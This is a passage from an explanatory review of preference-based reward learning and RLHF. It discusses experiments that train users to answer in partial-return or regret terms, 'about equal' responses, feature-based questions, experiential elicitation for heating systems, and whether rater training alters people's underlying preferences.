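Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so favoring shorter programs can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right explanation is short. The further claim that the right explanation is more complicated than the useless ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that human biases take a lot of information to describe, and that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational.

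Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and so must share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the weakest ones that would work, somewhere between assuming Boltzmann choice and assuming only simplicity. One attempt they considered promising starts with a planner close to Boltzmann choice and adjusts it to fit the user's behaviour. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others (2019) found it difficult, without prior knowledge, to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks. Skalse and Abate point out that Shah's learner inferred the response model and the reward in separate steps, whereas the theorem concerns learning both at once from the same data.

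Ghosal and colleagues' calibration gets around the theorem by adding information that behaviour alone doesn't supply. The user is assigned a known reward, so the learner can infer how they plan from what they do. But it has to assume that the user really adopted the assigned reward and will plan the same way when pursuing their own.

A weaker assumption is enough to rule out the perverse user who wants the opposite of what they choose. Knox and colleagues' identifiability proof requires only that users tend to pick the segment with less regret, not that they make Boltzmann errors. Few people would object to assuming that users usually pick what they think is better, but the assumption that they judge by regret is much more specific. The similarity-based user who picked C over B shows that this assumption can leave the learner almost certain of something false.

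## Changing the question or training the user to fit the model

A designer can also reduce the mismatch by getting users to answer in the way the learner assumes. A user who wants the courier to go north, but knows that the learner adds up rewards, could pick B over A because B collects more in its two steps. The learner would then interpret the answer correctly.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of doing this on a delivery map like the one described earlier. The researchers taught every participant the map's rewards. They then steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and did not steer a control group.

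### Showing, teaching and rewording

In one experiment, the screen showed each segment's partial return or its regret. For the courier, it would show scores of −2 and 0 for A and B, or "opportunity costs" of 0 and 2. The researchers didn't tell participants to use these numbers.

In another experiment, participants learned to work out either a path's "score so far" or its "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the van could still collect. When two segments start in the same place, the biggest possible final score ranks them by regret. Participants practised with feedback and then compared 50 new pairs. The question also changed, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?"

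The mildest intervention changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the share of answers each model predicts correctly if users make no mistakes, first for the control group and then for the group steered towards that model.

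| Intervention | People steered to partial return / to regret / control | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 / 43 / 42 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teaching the model | 10 / 10 / 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teaching it, then asking about the spaceship world | 10 / 10 / 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 / 9 / 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

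Steering people towards partial return worked every time, but steering them towards regret worked less well, partly because the control groups already leaned towards regret. In the spaceship world, people who had learned to calculate regret also found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation than those who had learned to calculate partial return.

The spaceship figures also weaken the earlier result that regret fitted untrained people better than partial return fitted trained ones. The result holds for average loss, but partial return correctly predicted 86 per cent of the trained group's answers, while regret correctly predicted only 73 per cent of the control group's.

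The significance tests treat every answer as a separate observation, although the answers in the smaller experiments came from only nine or ten people per group. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. In the teaching experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret lesson may therefore have taught people about the map as well as about regret.

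Showing the numbers can't be used in practice because it requires the true reward, which the learner is trying to find out. A lesson requires a known reward only for the practice task, and the designer can make one up. Rewording the question doesn't require a known reward.

### Better answers, worse rewards

Showing users the numbers and rewording the question each led to near-optimal policies more often for both models. Teaching users about regret also helped, even in the spaceship world, where it hadn't made their answers fit the regret model any better.

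By contrast, teaching users partial return on the delivery map made their answers fit the model much better, but the learned rewards led to worse policies than the control group's did. The researchers attribute this to the constant-shift problem, because their randomly chosen segments included too few in which a trip ended early. Adding 50 artificial answers about such segments improved the results. A user who follows a response model perfectly also reproduces its flaws. The control group may have avoided some of this harm because its answers partly reflected regret, and a partial return learner can mistake advantages for rewards and still plan well.

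### Letting users say "about equal"

A designer can also make questions easier to answer without teaching anyone a rule. If two routes seem equally good, a forced choice produces a random answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, let the user answer "about equal" instead. Their model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference the user notices:

P(user picks ξ₁) = logistic( R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂) − δ )

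P(user says "about equal") = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(user picks ξ₁) × P(user picks ξ₂)

The three probabilities add up to 1, and with δ = 0 the model reduces to ordinary Boltzmann choice. The next table applies it to the straight route and the coin route with δ = 1.

| Coin's value | Picks the straight route | Says "about equal" | Picks the coin route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 4 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
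| 8 | 0.7% | 4% | 95% |

An answer of "about equal" is therefore evidence that the coin is worth about 4, the value at which the two routes tie. In simulations, learners that allowed this answer found the reward faster, even when they also had to estimate δ.

### Choosing questions people can answer

Some questions are hard because the learner chose them badly. If a robot's estimate of the user's preferred speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second, it might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but few people could answer reliably. Volume removal can lead to such questions, while information gain avoids them. In four simulated tasks with forced choices, Bıyık and colleagues found that users made 2.8 to 3.5 mistakes on average with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Allowing users to answer "about equal" reduced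 these averages to 1.1 to 1.7 with information gain and 2.0 to 2.8 with volume removal.

To test both methods, 15 people compared trajectories in two simulations, one of a car and the other of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 compared trajectories of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

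The same paper proposes that the learner subtract a penalty for asking from each question's information gain, and stop once no question's gain exceeds its penalty. The proof that this is optimal covers only a fixed list of questions. Suppose the learner is 99 per cent sure that the coin is worth 2 rather than 8, the user is right nine times in ten, and the penalty is 0.03 bits per question. Another question yields only 0.025 bits, so the learner stops under this rule. But the answer has an 11 per cent chance of favouring 8, and the next question would then yield 0.18 bits. Asking once, and again only if the first answer favours 8, gains about 0.01 bits on average after penalties.

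### Asking which feature mattered

A user who picks the straight route over a coin route that runs through the pothole might object to the pothole or just to the extra steps. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for your preference? In the version of the model that they fitted to people's answers, the probability of naming feature f is proportional to

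exp( βf × |weight of f × difference in f between the trajectories| )

Suppose the learner knows every reward except the pothole's, which is either −6 or 0. With both rationality parameters at 1, the user's choice of the straight route gives odds of only 1.1 to 1 that the pothole matters. If the user then names the pothole as the reason, that answer alone gives odds of 55 to 1.

The learner multiplies the two probabilities as if mistakes in the answers were unrelated. If the user misread the map, that one error could produce both answers, and the learner would count it twice.

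In a small pilot study, people also made better comparisons when they had to name a feature in a second question. The estimated β for comparisons was 5.65 with the second question and 1.6 without it. The method tends to choose trajectories that differ in only a few features, which may explain much of this difference. The wording and choice of questions can therefore change β, so a value measured with one kind of question may be wrong for another.

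Ten people then trained a simulated car with 20 questions of each kind. When they compared the resulting driving styles in ten new situations, they chose the one learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. Each feature question required two answers, so the two kinds of question didn't take equal effort. The method also needs features that the designer can explain to users.

Participants could skip the feature question if they were unsure. Skipping helped in simulation, but learning got much worse when the learner accounted for possible skips in choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect volume removal caused this.

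### Asking about what the user has just experienced

In January, few people can say what a slightly cooler bedroom in July would be worth to them. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, assume that answers get noisier, and harder to give, as the question moves away from what the user has recently experienced. For two states x and x′, the noise is

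0.05 + 0.05 × ( |x − x′| + min over past states y of 1.01^(hours since y) × ( |x − y| + |x′ − y| ) )

If we count only indoor temperature in degrees, comparing 20 with 22 has a noise of 0.25 when the house is at 21, and 1.05 when it is at 30 and has never been cooler.

Their system asks users how much they would have to save on electricity to accept one degree of warming for an hour. The answer gives the size of a preference as well as its direction. It reveals only the difference between two rewards, but the constant-shift problem doesn't arise here because heating a house is a task with no endpoint.

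This makes the system's actions and questions depend on each other. The system may have to let the house cool before it can ask a useful question about cooler temperatures. Similarly, a courier might fetch the coin once before asking whether the detour was worth it.

A system that questioned the user only when it expected the answer to be worth the cost asked about 180 questions over 1,000 simulated hours. Its total reward after the cost of asking was $892, compared with $664 for a system that asked every hour. In another test, it asked more when winter changed to summer, but not when winter returned, because it had already learned the user's winter preferences. The experiments used real weather data but simulated users, and Perrault and Boutilier chose the noise formula themselves instead of measuring how people's accuracy declines.

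### Does training change the preference itself?

Someone who has spent half an hour learning to judge paths by their "score so far" may come to care about that score, in which case the designer would be measuring a preference that the training created.

Designers sometimes do this deliberately. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the OpenAI researchers who collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a language model, wrote the instructions, settled unclear cases themselves and tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. They said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Holding raters to the designer's preferences is reasonable if the raters work for the designer, but not if the system is supposed to serve the raters.

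*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* replies that its interventions don't change the user's reward function, only how the user turns it into an answer. This is possible. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) shifted people's answers by changing their beliefs about an agent's abilities. Someone who learns that a car steers badly may start to prefer the road away from the cliff without feeling any differently about cliffs.

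The participants' ratings also suggest that they could follow a rule without adopting it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who had learned partial return on the delivery map rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, while those who had learned regret rated theirs at 6.3. Answers that follow a rule the user only partly accepts can still be useful if the learner's model assumes that rule. If another designer later reuses answers based on partial return but assumes regret, the learner will misinterpret them.

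But the reply assumes that the user already has a fixed reward function. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review decades of research showing that people often form preferences on the spot, or answer without having any. In such cases, a lesson could help create the preference. The delivery-map experiments couldn't detect this because the researchers had assigned everyone the same rewards.

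To find out whether training changes people's preferences or only how they express them, one would have to let people use their own preferences and test them before and after. Complete routes are useful because regret and partial return make the same predictions about them when nothing is random. Suppose a user who judges by regret with β = 1 learns to answer by partial return. They should now pick segment A over B 12 per cent of the time instead of 88, but still pick the complete straight route over the coin route 88 per cent of the time. If they start choosing the coin route more often, the training has changed more than how they express their preference.

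One could also train one group of users to answer comparison queries by partial return and another by regret, then learn each group's rewards with the matching model. If training changes only how users express what they want, the two sets of rewards should agree on average, apart from whatever partial return can't identify.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual datasets contain only the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, so they can't show whether a rater's state has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether preferences stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and whether they predict what people do. But a user whom the lesson permanently persuaded could pass all three checks, so the test before training still matters.
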